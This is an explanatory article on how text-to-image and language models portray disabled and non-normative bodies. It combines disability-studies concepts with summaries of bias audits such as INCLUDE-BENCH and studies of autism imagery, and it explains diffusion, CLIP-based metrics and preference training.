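# How generative AI represents disabled and non-normative bodies

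## Disability, the idea of a normal body, and how generative models are made

Generative AI includes text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts, and language models, which write answers, stories and descriptions. Many of these outputs depict people, and a representative sample of people would include many who are disabled. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that 1.3 billion people, roughly 16% of the world's population, are disabled. Researchers audit generative systems by giving them many prompts and examining the outputs. They take their methods from machine learning and much of their vocabulary from disability studies, the academic study of how societies treat differences of body and mind.

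### Medical and social models

A wheelchair user cannot get into a building with steps at the entrance. On the medical model of disability, her impairment is the problem and the remedy is to treat or cure it. On the social model, the steps are the problem and the remedy is a ramp. The social model goes back to the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British activist group of the 1970s. The model's founding text, UPIAS's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1975), states that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". This claim depends on distinguishing impairment, a feature of the body such as a missing arm, from disability, the exclusion that society adds to it.

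The social model has limits. UPIAS wrote about physical impairment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry notes that scholars and activists have long criticised the resulting neglect of intellectual and psychiatric disability. Some difficulties, such as chronic pain, would also remain if every barrier were removed. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) tries to combine the medical and social models. According to *Conceptual Models of Disability*, from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation, the ICF describes body functions, individual activities and social participation, along with the personal and environmental factors that affect all of them. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, AI researchers Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) used the ICF's list of activities to write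 image prompts such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book".

Kim and colleagues at Microsoft extend the social model to software. They hold that a badly designed computer system can produce a disabling moment, just as a flight of steps can.

Ableism refers to attitudes and arrangements that treat non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard and others as lesser. Open contempt for disabled people is ableist, and so is a job application form that works only with a mouse. Arrangements like the form can be ableist without anyone intending it, so the concept can also apply to the output of a machine that has no attitudes.

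The terms used for disabled people are disputed. Person-first language ("people with disabilities") puts the person before the condition, so that the condition does not define them. Identity-first language ("disabled people", "autistic people") treats disability as part of who someone is, or as something society does to them. The Australian comedian and activist Stella Young deliberately used "disabled people" to make the point that society disables people, in a 2014 talk excerpted in the Disability Visibility Project's *Stella Young, Inspiration Porn, and the Objectification of Disabled People* (2014). Preferences vary by community and neither form is generally accepted, so Kim and colleagues told the people judging model outputs to go by each community's norms and not by wording alone. Auditors face the same problem when they write prompts. Lichtenberg and colleagues, for example, tested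 the category "mute", a word many Deaf people find insulting.

### Disabled and non-normative bodies

A non-normative body departs from what a society treats as standard in form, size, face, function or gender presentation. Many disabled people have such a body, but the two categories are not the same. The textbook chapter *Disability* summarises the Americans with Disabilities Act as requiring a disability to be an impairment that substantially limits one or more life activities. A fat person in good health may not meet that test or want the label, but will still encounter narrow seats and unkind remarks. A facial scar may cause someone no difficulty except other people's reactions.

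A Deaf person may meet the legal definition of disability but reject its terms. Many people who write "Deaf" with a capital letter regard themselves as members of a community with its own language, and scholars in Deaf studies use the term "Deaf-gain" in contrast to the medical term "hearing loss". They don't accept "hearing impaired" as a compromise. The keyword essay *Impairment* describes that usage as a euphemism that replaced words like "handicapped".

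Many disabled people have bodies that look entirely standard, including most people with depression, diabetes or dyslexia. A picture can hardly show such a disability without a prop or a facial expression. Lichtenberg and colleagues left cognitive and intellectual disabilities out of their image benchmark because these are harder to see. The choice is understandable, but it means that evidence about pictures mostly concerns visible disability.

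### How the average became an ideal

Davis (2016), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *The Disability Studies Reader*, argues that the norm implied by "non-normative" is a recent invention. The word "normal" did not mean "conforming to the common type" in English until around 1840. Before that it meant "perpendicular," a sense that came from the carpenter's square.

Older European art had an ideal body rather than a normal one. In a story from Pliny, the painter Zeuxis portrayed Aphrodite by combining the best feature of each beautiful woman in the city of Crotona, because no single woman matched the ideal. Davis argues that when the standard is a goddess, everyone falls short, so nobody is under pressure to match it.

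Statistics changed the standard in two steps. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, took the first. Astronomers located a star by plotting many imperfect sightings, which cluster around the true position in a bell-shaped curve, and they treated sightings far from the centre as errors. Quetelet applied the same curve to human height and weight and derived from it an "average man", with average morals as well as an average body. He also judged people by their distance from the centre. He wrote that an individual with all the qualities of the average man would represent greatness, beauty and goodness, and he linked deviation from the mean with ugliness, vice and sickness.

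If distance from the average is error, then great height and high intelligence are errors too, and Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted more of both. He therefore ranked people by dividing the curve into quarters, with the desired trait at the top. In Davis's reading, this created a new kind of ideal that everyone was obliged to approach, and it made the people at the bottom a problem for the state to remove. The category was broad from the start and included both disabled and otherwise unusual bodies. The London department headed by Galton's follower Karl Pearson collected data on the inheritance of deafness and "insanity", as well as cleft palate and extra fingers.

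Davis's dictionary dates show when English speakers named an idea, which may be later than when they began to hold it, and he introduces this evidence with an "if". He also writes that all phenomena conform to a bell curve, which is false, since incomes do not. The quotations from Quetelet and the account of Galton's ranking are enough to support the argument without either point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2011) also connects the general concept of disability with nineteenth-century science.

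The literary scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson called the person at the centre of the curve the "normate". A review from the Centre for Medical Humanities quotes a definition of the term as the constructed identity of people whose bodies and cultural capital give them a position of authority. She took the word from the sociologist Daryl Evans, who had used it mockingly at a conference, according to a review in Breath & Shadow. Few people match the normate in every respect, but it is the default one imagines on hearing only "a person".

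Her later concept of the "misfit", from a 2011 essay, shifts attention from the person to the encounter between the person and their surroundings. A square peg misfits a round hole, but neither is at fault alone. Similarly, a wheelchair user fits in a building with a lift and misfits in one without. The surroundings in a picture are therefore part of its subject. A picture of a wheelchair in front of a staircase portrays a different situation from one of a wheelchair on a ramp, even if the person is drawn identically.

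### Four ways to photograph disability

By the early twentieth century, polite society found the public display of disabled people offensive, and institutions kept many disabled people out of sight. Garland-Thomson argued that photography allowed the staring to continue. She sorted more than a century of popular photographs into four modes, which Robert McRuer summarises in *Crip Eye for the Normate Guy* (2005). Several of the examples below come from Anderson's *Identity and Representation in the 2017 Disability March*.

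- The wondrous mode places the disabled person above the viewer, as an object of awe. Circuses advertised "Armless Wonders" who used scissors with their feet, though a photograph of someone eating lunch can work in the same way.
- The sentimental mode places the person below the viewer, as someone to pity and protect, and very often that person is a child. A 1943 poster for the March of Dimes, an American polio charity, shows a skeletal figure grasping at a frightened child's legs.
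- The exotic mode makes the person alien and distant, sometimes erotic. The freak show is the model for it.
- The realistic mode brings the person close and plays down the difference between viewer and viewed. News and commercial photographs often use it.

Garland-Thomson argued that the last mode is no less constructed than the other three, though it might seem to be the correct one, and McRuer's *Crip Theory* stresses this point. Anderson adds that realistic images have also served as object lessons, for example about what an unsafe workplace does to a worker. The warning is relevant to image generators because their output can look exactly like a photograph and still be thoroughly sentimental.

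Stella Young's term "inspiration porn" describes a modern relative of the wondrous mode. The phrase may be older, but she made it famous with a 2012 article. In *I'm not here for your inspiration*, Young defines it as an image of a disabled person, often a child, doing something ordinary, with a caption such as "your excuse is invalid". One of her examples is a girl with no hands who draws with a pencil in her mouth. Young observes that this is simply the best way for the girl to draw. The image is meant to make non-disabled viewers feel better about their own lives, and it rests on the assumption that the girl's life must be terrible. In her 2014 talk, transcribed on Speakola, Young defended the word "porn" by arguing that such images objectify one group for another's benefit.

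Her objection can apply even to pictures that most people would call positive, such as one of a smiling, successful disabled person. Counting smiles or flattering adjectives therefore cannot settle whether a portrayal is good.

### Harm through portrayal

Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that stereotypes or demeans it, or leaves the group out. Researchers distinguish it from allocative harm, in which someone loses a job, a loan or a benefit, and from quality-of-service harm, in which a product works worse for some users than for others. A speech recogniser that fails on a stammer does quality-of-service harm, and a hiring program that rejects applicants who stammer does allocative harm. An image generator does representational harm if it never shows people who stammer doing a job, or shows them only as miserable, even if no individual can point to a loss.

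In practice, representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms overlap. Kim and colleagues describe a Deaf user who asks about careers and receives a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. The answer stereotypes the user, is worse than the one a hearing person would get, and could keep the user out of a career. Their own scheme classifies allocative and quality-of-service harms as representational.

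Representational harm is also harder to measure than a refused loan. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite research linking such portrayals to negative cognitive and emotional outcomes and to people's loss of control over how others depict them, but any single picture contributes only a small, diffuse part of the harm. The case for taking this harm seriously rests largely on scale, since a system that makes millions of pictures repeats the same portrayal far more often than any photographer could.

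### How image models work

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. Developers first collect a very large number of pictures with captions, mostly from the web. Training then repeats one exercise, billions of times over:

1. Take a picture and its caption.
2. Add random noise to the picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains.
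3. Give the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption to a neural network, which predicts the noise.
4. Compare the prediction with the noise actually added, and adjust the network's internal numbers so that the error shrinks slightly.

The caption helps because it narrows down what might lie under the noise. Over many examples, the network learns which shapes go with which words, but only for words that appear in the captions. For example, a photograph of a runner on a prosthetic leg, captioned "man running", does not help the network link the word "prosthetic" to the object.

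To make a picture, the system starts from noise and a user's prompt. The network predicts the noise, the system subtracts part of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until an image appears. A setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single output proves little about a model. Lichtenberg and colleagues generated 20 images for every prompt. Some generators work differently. Janus-Pro, one of the 17 models they tested, builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

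CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, connects images with text. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, moving each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions. Matching images and descriptions therefore end up with similar embeddings. Some image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, use CLIP's text network to process the prompt.

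CLIPScore uses that closeness as a measure of how well an image matches a text. In the form that Lichtenberg and colleagues use,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(I, T) = \mathbf{I}^{\top}\mathbf{T}$$

where **I** is the embedding of the image and **T** that of the text. The operation multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When both embeddings have length one, the score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means a closer match. (The original definition also rescales the result and sets negative values to zero.) Real scores occupy a narrow band. When Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted their images into ten clusters, the cluster averages ran from 0.16 to 0.24, so differences of a few hundredths can matter. A high score means that the image resembles the pictures that usually accompany such words online, which is a different thing from an accurate picture of a disabled person.

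### How language models work, and what preference training adds

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing into short pieces called tokens, and at each position the model estimates how likely every possible token is to come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns the habits of the source texts along with their grammar. Young complained that journalists could hardly write about a disabled person without "suffers from", "wheelchair bound" or "inspirational". If such phrases are common in the training text, a model that predicts that text well will also assign them a high probability.

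This first stage produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers to turn it into an assistant. Preference training usually follows. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original version. Developers can train image generators the same way, with people choosing between pictures. The reward model predicts the preferences of the people whose choices trained it, so it matters who they were, what instructions they had, and whether any of them were disabled.

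## Stereotypes in generated images of disabled people

The prompt "a person with a disability" does not specify the disability or the person's age, sex or surroundings. An image generator fills in these details, often repeating the same choices from one image to the next.

### Why a wheelchair stands for disability

A feature can dominate people's picture of a group without being common in that group. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with an economic model that builds on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the model, people who think about a group give too much weight to its representative types, meaning the types that occur more often in that group than in a reference group. The representativeness of a type *t* for a group *G* is then a ratio:

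$$R(t, G) = \frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid \text{reference group})}$$

Take an imaginary town of 1,000 people, 200 of them disabled, with these invented figures:

| | Of 200 disabled people | Of 800 non-disabled people | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wears glasses | 140 (70%) | 480 (60%) | 1.2 |
| Uses a wheelchair | 16 (8%) | 1 (0.125%), with a broken leg | 64 |

Far more of the disabled residents wear glasses than use a wheelchair, but glasses barely help to tell them apart from non-disabled residents. Someone who sees a wheelchair and guesses that its user is disabled will be right 16 times out of 17. But it is a mistake to picture a wheelchair on hearing that someone is disabled, because that picture is wrong for 184 of the 200 disabled residents. Bordalo and colleagues describe inaccurate stereotypes as a form of base-rate neglect, in which people attend to how distinctive a feature is and forget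 how rare it is.

Lichtenberg and colleagues cite official estimates that 28.7% of American adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if every adult with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, wheelchair users would make up about 43% of disabled adults. The actual share is lower, because many people with mobility impairments walk, with or without a cane.

On this account a stereotype contains a "kernel of truth", since wheelchair users are more common among disabled people than among non-disabled people. The stereotype also depends on which groups are compared. Wheelchairs would be less distinctive of disabled people if the comparison were with hospital patients, whom porters often push around in them. The distortion is greatest when two groups are alike, and disabled and non-disabled people do mostly the same things each day. The stereotype leaves out activities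 such as cooking and commuting because they don't distinguish the two groups.

Lichtenberg and colleagues apply Bordalo and colleagues' account of human judgement to image generators. They expect generators to over-weight the most diagnostic visual features and so produce pictures that are easy to recognise and much alike. A generator could also produce such pictures by copying the photographs that people caption "disabled", and researchers cannot distinguish between the two explanations by auditing its pictures.

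### What disabled viewers objected to

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated images. The participants repeatedly saw the same reductive archetypes for particular disabilities, and they worried that the images would reproduce society's prejudices. The study appeared in May 2024, so its images come from models that are now several generations old, but later researchers still use its list of complaints.

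That list contains 17 kinds of stereotype, according to Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*. They sorted the 12 that a viewer can spot in a single picture into four groups:

- **Pity.** The person looks sad, lonely or idle, sometimes with a curled-up posture and a grey or blue colour scheme.
- **The extraordinary.** The person is a superhero with glowing body parts or an over-engineered bionic limb, or the picture looks like a still from a horror film.
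- **Healthcare and death.** An everyday prompt produces a doctor's office. In one picture, clouds and a rainbow make the person seem to be passing into an afterlife.
- **Devices.** The equipment is outdated, misused or wrongly drawn, or it takes over the picture, as when the frame cuts off a wheelchair user's head.

Most of this is older than computing. The pitiful figures belong to Garland-Thomson's sentimental mode and the superheroes to her wondrous mode.

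The remaining stereotypes show up only across a set of pictures. A picture of a wheelchair user reading a book is fine on its own, but it is a problem if every request for a disabled person produces one. Similarly, in their guidance for users, Mack and colleagues accept an occasional sad picture, especially where the context calls for it, but warn against a set in which everyone is sad.

Two researchers applied the four groups fairly consistently when coding batches of 60 images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.74 and 0.79 for three of the groups. It was only 0.37 for healthcare and death, although they gave the same answer 90% of the time. Kappa tends to fall in this way when a category is rare. The researchers found enough examples to show study participants ten from each group.

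Focus groups are good at establishing which portrayals bother people, and why. They can't show how often a model produces them, which takes counting.

### The default wheelchair

In 2024, human annotators labelled images that four popular models generated from the prompts "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". They reviewed 2,000 images per prompt from SDXL Turbo, a small open model, and 50 per prompt from each of the other three. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for each prompt, with the figure for "a disabled man" first.

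| Model | In a wheelchair | Looks over 40 | Looks sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.7 / 61.5 | 52.3 / 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98 / 98 | 92 / 72 | 62 / 40 |
| Midjourney v6 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 54 | 78 / 78 |
| DALL·E 3 | 98 / 100 | 16 / 16 | 0 / 0 |

The overwhelming majority of the images in the table showed wheelchairs, almost all of them manual. The results for age and mood are less clear because nobody generated matching images of non-disabled men and women, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with disability. The threshold for looking old was also low, at 40. DALL·E 3 still showed disabled people in wheelchairs, but they were mostly young and never sad, and many were exaggeratedly muscular, so its images presented them as heroic rather than pitiable.

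*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) describes a tool that runs an object detector over generated pictures and counts what it finds. Nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. More specific prompts produced other stereotypes. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys, and "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with "a limb difference" typically wore shorts that exposed the limb, and some held branch-like sticks that may represent crutches.

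A user can try to avoid a stereotype with a negative prompt. At each step of generation, guidance compares the network's noise prediction for the prompt with its prediction for an empty text, and moves the image away from the empty-text prediction. If the user replaces the empty text with "wheelchair", the image moves away from wheelchairs. This helps only users who already know what they want to avoid, and Mack's participants complained about having to engineer prompts to get a reasonable variety of people.

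Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, measured the default another way. In July 2025 they had Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DALL·E 3 each make 100 pictures for "photo of a person with a disability", and 100 each for a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They then used CLIP embeddings to measure how closely the general pictures resembled each specific set, with 1 meaning identical:

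| Similarity of the general prompt to | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blindness | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deafness | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Depictions of disability by both SDXL and DALL·E 3 were closest to mobility impairment. Its CLIP score exceeded the average of the other two categories by about 0.09 in SDXL and 0.05 in DALL·E 3. CLIP scores also reflect colour and lighting, so Tian and colleagues use them only to rank the categories.

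*Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation* (Ertman, 2025), a master's thesis in psychology, found a wide diversity of disabilities in 50 pictures that DALL·E 3 made for "person with a disability". This may conflict with the other results less than it appears to, since a varied set of pictures can still, on average, resemble mobility impairment more than anything else. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 finding that nearly all the pictures showed wheelchairs. The prompts differed ("a disabled man" against "person with a disability"), and DALL·E 3 is a commercial service that refines users' prompts before generating images, so its behaviour may have changed between the two experiments.

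### INCLUDE-BENCH

Lichtenberg and colleagues released INCLUDE-BENCH, by far the largest of these audits, in July 2026. Its 352 prompts consist of 44 sentence patterns, each in eight versions. The baseline version mentions no disability, two versions use a general word ("disabled", "impaired"), and five use a specific one ("blind", "deaf", "deafblind", "mute", "mobility impaired"). One pattern is "Photo of a … person". Another 12 add an age, race or gender, 12 put the person somewhere such as a museum, and 19 give the person something to do. Fifteen open models and two closed ones, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, each made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 119,680. The models range from Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, to FLUX.2-dev.

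Software did all the analysis. One program cut out the largest person in each picture so that backgrounds would not affect the results. An algorithm sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters by visual similarity, and a vision-language model captioned each cut-out to show what the images in a cluster had in common.

Two of the ten clusters consist mainly of elderly people in wheelchairs. The cluster of men is associated with prompts about commuting, parks and sport, and the cluster of women with prompts about home, cafés and cleaning. The women tend to smile. Prompts with "mobility impaired" or "disabled" produced 90% of the men's cluster and 81% of the women's. Since each version of the prompts produced an eighth of all pictures, these shares imply that the two clusters contain about four-fifths of the "mobility impaired" pictures and almost three-quarters of the "disabled" ones. By the same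 calculation, they contain only about 15% of the pictures for "impaired", a near-synonym. The default image of an elderly person in a wheelchair therefore seems to be tied more to the word "disabled" than to the general idea of disability.

A third cluster, mostly from prompts containing "blind" or "deafblind", features blindfolds. The representativeness account explains wheelchairs well but blindfolds badly. Blind people don't usually wear blindfolds, so the models have no real group difference to exaggerate. Blindfolds reflect how sighted people imagine or act out blindness, and the models probably learned the association from symbolic pictures. The models had fewer visual cues to draw on for deafness. Pictures for "deaf" prompts often emphasise hands, but many fell into the same clusters as pictures of people with no disability.

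#### Age, race and gender

Lichtenberg and colleagues also had the vision-language model judge each person's age, race and gender. For every combination they divided its frequency under a disability term by its frequency in the baseline. A value of 1 means no change. These are some of the results:

| | Mobility impaired | Disabled | Blind | Mute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older white women | 19.62 | 11.40 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
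| Older white men | 9.37 | 7.50 | 7.19 | 1.83 |
| Older Asian men | 2.91 | 3.09 | 5.49 | 2.97 |
| Young white women | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Young Asian men | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Older white women appeared 19.6 times as often in "mobility impaired" pictures as in the baseline. This ratio does not measure their share of the pictures. If they made up one in 200 baseline pictures, for example, they would make up about one in ten "mobility impaired" ones. The ratio is high partly because image models rarely produce pictures of old people unless prompted, which makes the baseline small.

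Some of the skew reflects reality. Disability is more common with age, and Lichtenberg and colleagues cite figures of 20% for women and 12% for men. They conclude that the models under-represent non-white disabled people. Their table only partly supports this, because older Asian men are also over-represented, though less than older white men. Age accounts for more of the pattern than race does.

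#### How varied the pictures are

To measure variety, INCLUDE-BENCH uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many different kinds of picture a set contains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of the *n* pictures from their CLIP embeddings, and arrange the values in a table **K**.
2. Divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1 and show how far the set splits into separate kinds.
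3. Combine them:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two of the *n* pictures have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so the score counts them as about 1.4 kinds of picture.

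Of the ten clusters, the two showing wheelchairs had the lowest Vendi scores, both 1.96, compared with 2.05 to 2.86 for the others. They also had the highest CLIPScores, 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.20 or less for the others. Lichtenberg and colleagues call this a trade-off between alignment and diversity, because the images that best match the text are also the most alike. However, both measures rely on CLIP, which may contain the same stereotype they are being used to detect.

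#### Warmth and competence

According to the Stereotype Content Model from social psychology, people judge groups by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how able it seems). Survey respondents usually rate disabled people high on warmth and low on competence, a combination that attracts pity.

INCLUDE-BENCH converts this into a score for pictures. For competence, the researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of phrases such as "confident" and "smart" and did the same for phrases such as "lazy" and "ignorant". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction, and a picture's score is how far its own embedding points that way:

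$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_C = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c^+} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c^-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c^+} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{c^-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(I) = \mathbf{I} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}_C$$

Warmth works the same way, with words such as "friendly" and "cold".

Pictures of "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" people scored lowest on both warmth and competence. The baseline pictures had the highest competence, and those of blind and deaf people fell in between. Giving the disabled person something to do raised competence more than any other change to the prompt. The low warmth is surprising, since surveys find high warmth. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that it matches studies of people's implicit associations, which are negative on both dimensions, and suggest that survey respondents may be too polite to reveal these associations. That could be right, but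 nobody checked the scores against the judgments of human viewers. The scores reflect which words CLIP associates with a picture, and CLIP might rate an ordinary photograph of a wheelchair user just as low.

No disabled person annotated any of the pictures, because of the benchmark's size. The benchmark also leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities, although in the figures Lichtenberg and colleagues cite, cognitive impairment is the most common disability among American adults, at 13.8%.

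### Doctors and patients

Ertman asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of disabled patients and of disabled people in a high-status job, as doctors, with 50 pictures per prompt. "Patient with a disability" produced a visibly disabled patient every time, and 70% of the pictures showed a physical disability. "Doctor with a disability" produced a disabled doctor 92% of the time. Of those doctors, 94% had a physical disability and 6% a sensory one, and none had a cognitive, developmental, neurological or mental one.

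The last prompt was "doctor with a disability and a patient without a disability". DALL·E 3 drew a doctor with no disability in 64% of cases and a disabled patient in 70%. The model may associate disability more with patients than with doctors, or it may have attached the description to the wrong person, as image generators often do when a prompt mentions two people. Swapping the roles in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. If DALL·E 3 seldom made the reverse mistake, drawing a disabled doctor when the prompt specified a disabled patient, prejudice would be the better explanation.

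### Conditions with no device to draw

Tian and colleagues also had SDXL and DALL·E 3 make 100 pictures each of people with depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety disorders, which a generator has to show through faces, posture and light. They compared the two models to see whether efforts to reduce bias make a difference. OpenAI says it takes steps to diversify how DALL·E 3 portrays loosely specified groups, while SDXL's developers intervened much less.

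A vision-language model described the overall mood of each picture, and a second program classified the description as positive, neutral or negative. It rated 99.3% of SDXL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's as negative. However, when three people compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, they chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to context, since DALL·E 3 often placed a lone figure in a dark or muted room, and the software tended to return "neutral" whenever the face showed no obvious emotion.

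From this they infer that strong mitigation can backfire by making pictures of physical disability more positive and pictures of mental illness more negative, which widens the gap between them. Their results don't support this. The software rated 62.7% of DALL·E 3's pictures of physical and sensory disabilities negative in mood, against 34.3% of SDXL's, so the gap between the two kinds of disability was smaller in DALL·E 3. The human judges also chose the mental-illness picture as the more negative one slightly less often for DALL·E 3 (85%) than for SDXL (96%), though this difference could be due to chance. The two models also differ in training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of mitigation. Only one of the three judges, none of whom was disabled, showed a statistically significant preference in the comparison between models.

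Both models did portray mental illness more negatively than blindness, deafness or mobility impairment, and this difference appeared in both the software's count and the judges'. Some sadness in a picture of depression is reasonable, but showing every person with an anxiety disorder in a dark room is a stereotype, just as showing every disabled person in a wheelchair is.

Autism is harder still to show in a picture. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, wrote 53 prompts about autistic people and autism itself, phrased as neutrally as they could manage. Two members of the team are autistic. Each image got one point for each of ten features that autistic people have criticised:

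- a child, or mostly children
- white people
- males
- a puzzle piece
- the colour blue
- an altered brain or head
- isolation
- medical themes
- negative or blank emotion
- a "nerd"

The models' average scores were mostly between 3 and 4. Points are easy to get on this scale, since an image of a cheerful white boy scores 3 without any other cue. But in a control set, where the researchers removed "autistic" from the prompts or replaced "autism" with "neurotypicality", scores fell sharply for every model. The puzzle piece, one of the most common motifs for autism, almost disappeared. With "autistic" in the prompt, figures in group scenes focused on objects and ignored one another, even when they sat side by side.

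Males outnumbered females 281 to 86, or about three to one. That is close to the ratio in clinical diagnoses, which Wodziński and colleagues attribute to biased diagnostic methods. A model that matched the diagnostic statistics would be accurate by that standard but would still help to hide autistic women. Medical imagery was almost absent, although critics often complain about it in news and film portrayals of autism.

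Asking the models to avoid a stereotype did not reliably work. Given the prompt "Visualize autism without using a puzzle theme", every model except DeepSeek's Janus-Pro still included puzzle pieces. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that the word "puzzle" influences the picture more strongly than the word "without".

### What has changed between model generations

Wodziński and colleagues ran their prompts twice, mostly about a year apart, on older and newer versions of the models. They conclude that technical progress left the level of stereotyping largely unaffected. The average number of stereotypes per picture, out of ten, gives a more mixed result:

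| Older → newer version | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 → 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 | Yes, medium effect |
| DALL·E 3, April 2024 → August 2025 | 2.91 | 3.53 | Yes, small effect |
| Midjourney 5.1 → 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 | No |
| Janus-Pro, earlier → later | 3.36 | 3.28 | No |

Stable Diffusion clearly improved and DALL·E 3 became slightly worse, so an overall average hides both changes. The team also compared SDXL with FLUX.1 Pro, a different model, but gives two incompatible averages for FLUX (2.93 and 4.15), so that comparison is unusable. The team ran most prompts only once per model in each round, so a shift as small as DALL·E 3's could easily reverse in another run.

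In images of disability in general, mood and age have changed most clearly. In 2024, DALL·E 3 already generated young, cheerful disabled people where competing models generated older, sadder ones. Developers can evidently change these traits, although Mack's focus groups were not asking for muscular heroes in wheelchairs. The range of disabilities shown has improved less. DALL·E 3 favoured mobility impairments less than SDXL did, and Ertman's varied pictures are encouraging, but two years after the first audits, Lichtenberg and colleagues still found that wheelchairs predominated in every model they tested.

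Users may be part of the reason that generated images stereotype disabled people. In Mack and colleagues' experiments with 103 people, many wanted the person in the picture to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype to achieve this. A generator that reflected the real variety of disabled people would often show someone with no visible sign of disability, and some of those users would think the picture was a mistake.

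## Disabled bodies and devices that image models omit or draw wrongly

An image generator asked for a blind person using a braille display, a device that raises small pins so that its user can read a screen by touch, might erase the disability by showing a person at an ordinary laptop with no sign of blindness. It might also misrender the display, attempting to draw it but producing a sheet of paper instead. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) mentions this error. Or the generator might draw the display perfectly but stereotype its user as a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog, an image so common online that one of Thieme's Kenyan partners struggled to find alternatives.

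One picture can contain several of these faults, but different people notice different ones. A sighted viewer who has never seen a braille display may well accept an image that shows paper instead. An image can also be stereotyped even when every detail is accurate.

### Three kinds of erasure

Disabled people can be missing from pictures whose prompts don't mention disability, such as "photo of a person at a museum". INCLUDE-BENCH contains almost 15,000 pictures from such prompts, but Lichtenberg and colleagues used them as a baseline and did not count the disabled people in them. Their cluster figures imply that at most about a tenth of these pictures belong to the two clusters of elderly wheelchair users, and the real share is probably much smaller.

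A generator can also leave out a disability that the prompt names. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to distinguish sensory disabilities from no impairment. Their figures imply that about half of the "deaf" pictures fell into the four clusters where baseline pictures were the largest group or tied for it, compared with 57% of the baseline pictures themselves. This overlap is not strong evidence of erasure, because many of the "deaf" pictures may be accurate. A deaf person who isn't signing or wearing a hearing aid usually looks like anyone else in a photograph.

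Finally, some conditions may never appear, whatever the prompt. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite a community-led evaluation by Bennett, Kane and Harrington that reported failures to generate certain conditions. The clearest example comes from 3D avatars, many of which are made with tools built on SMPL, a standard body model that describes a person through adjustable numbers for pose and shape. According to *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), SMPL is designed around a normative body. A user can make the figure taller or heavier, but no setting removes a forearm. Researchers have built systems that allow for missing limbs, but two approaches the paper describes can only end a limb at a joint, so they can't represent a forearm that stops halfway to the wrist.

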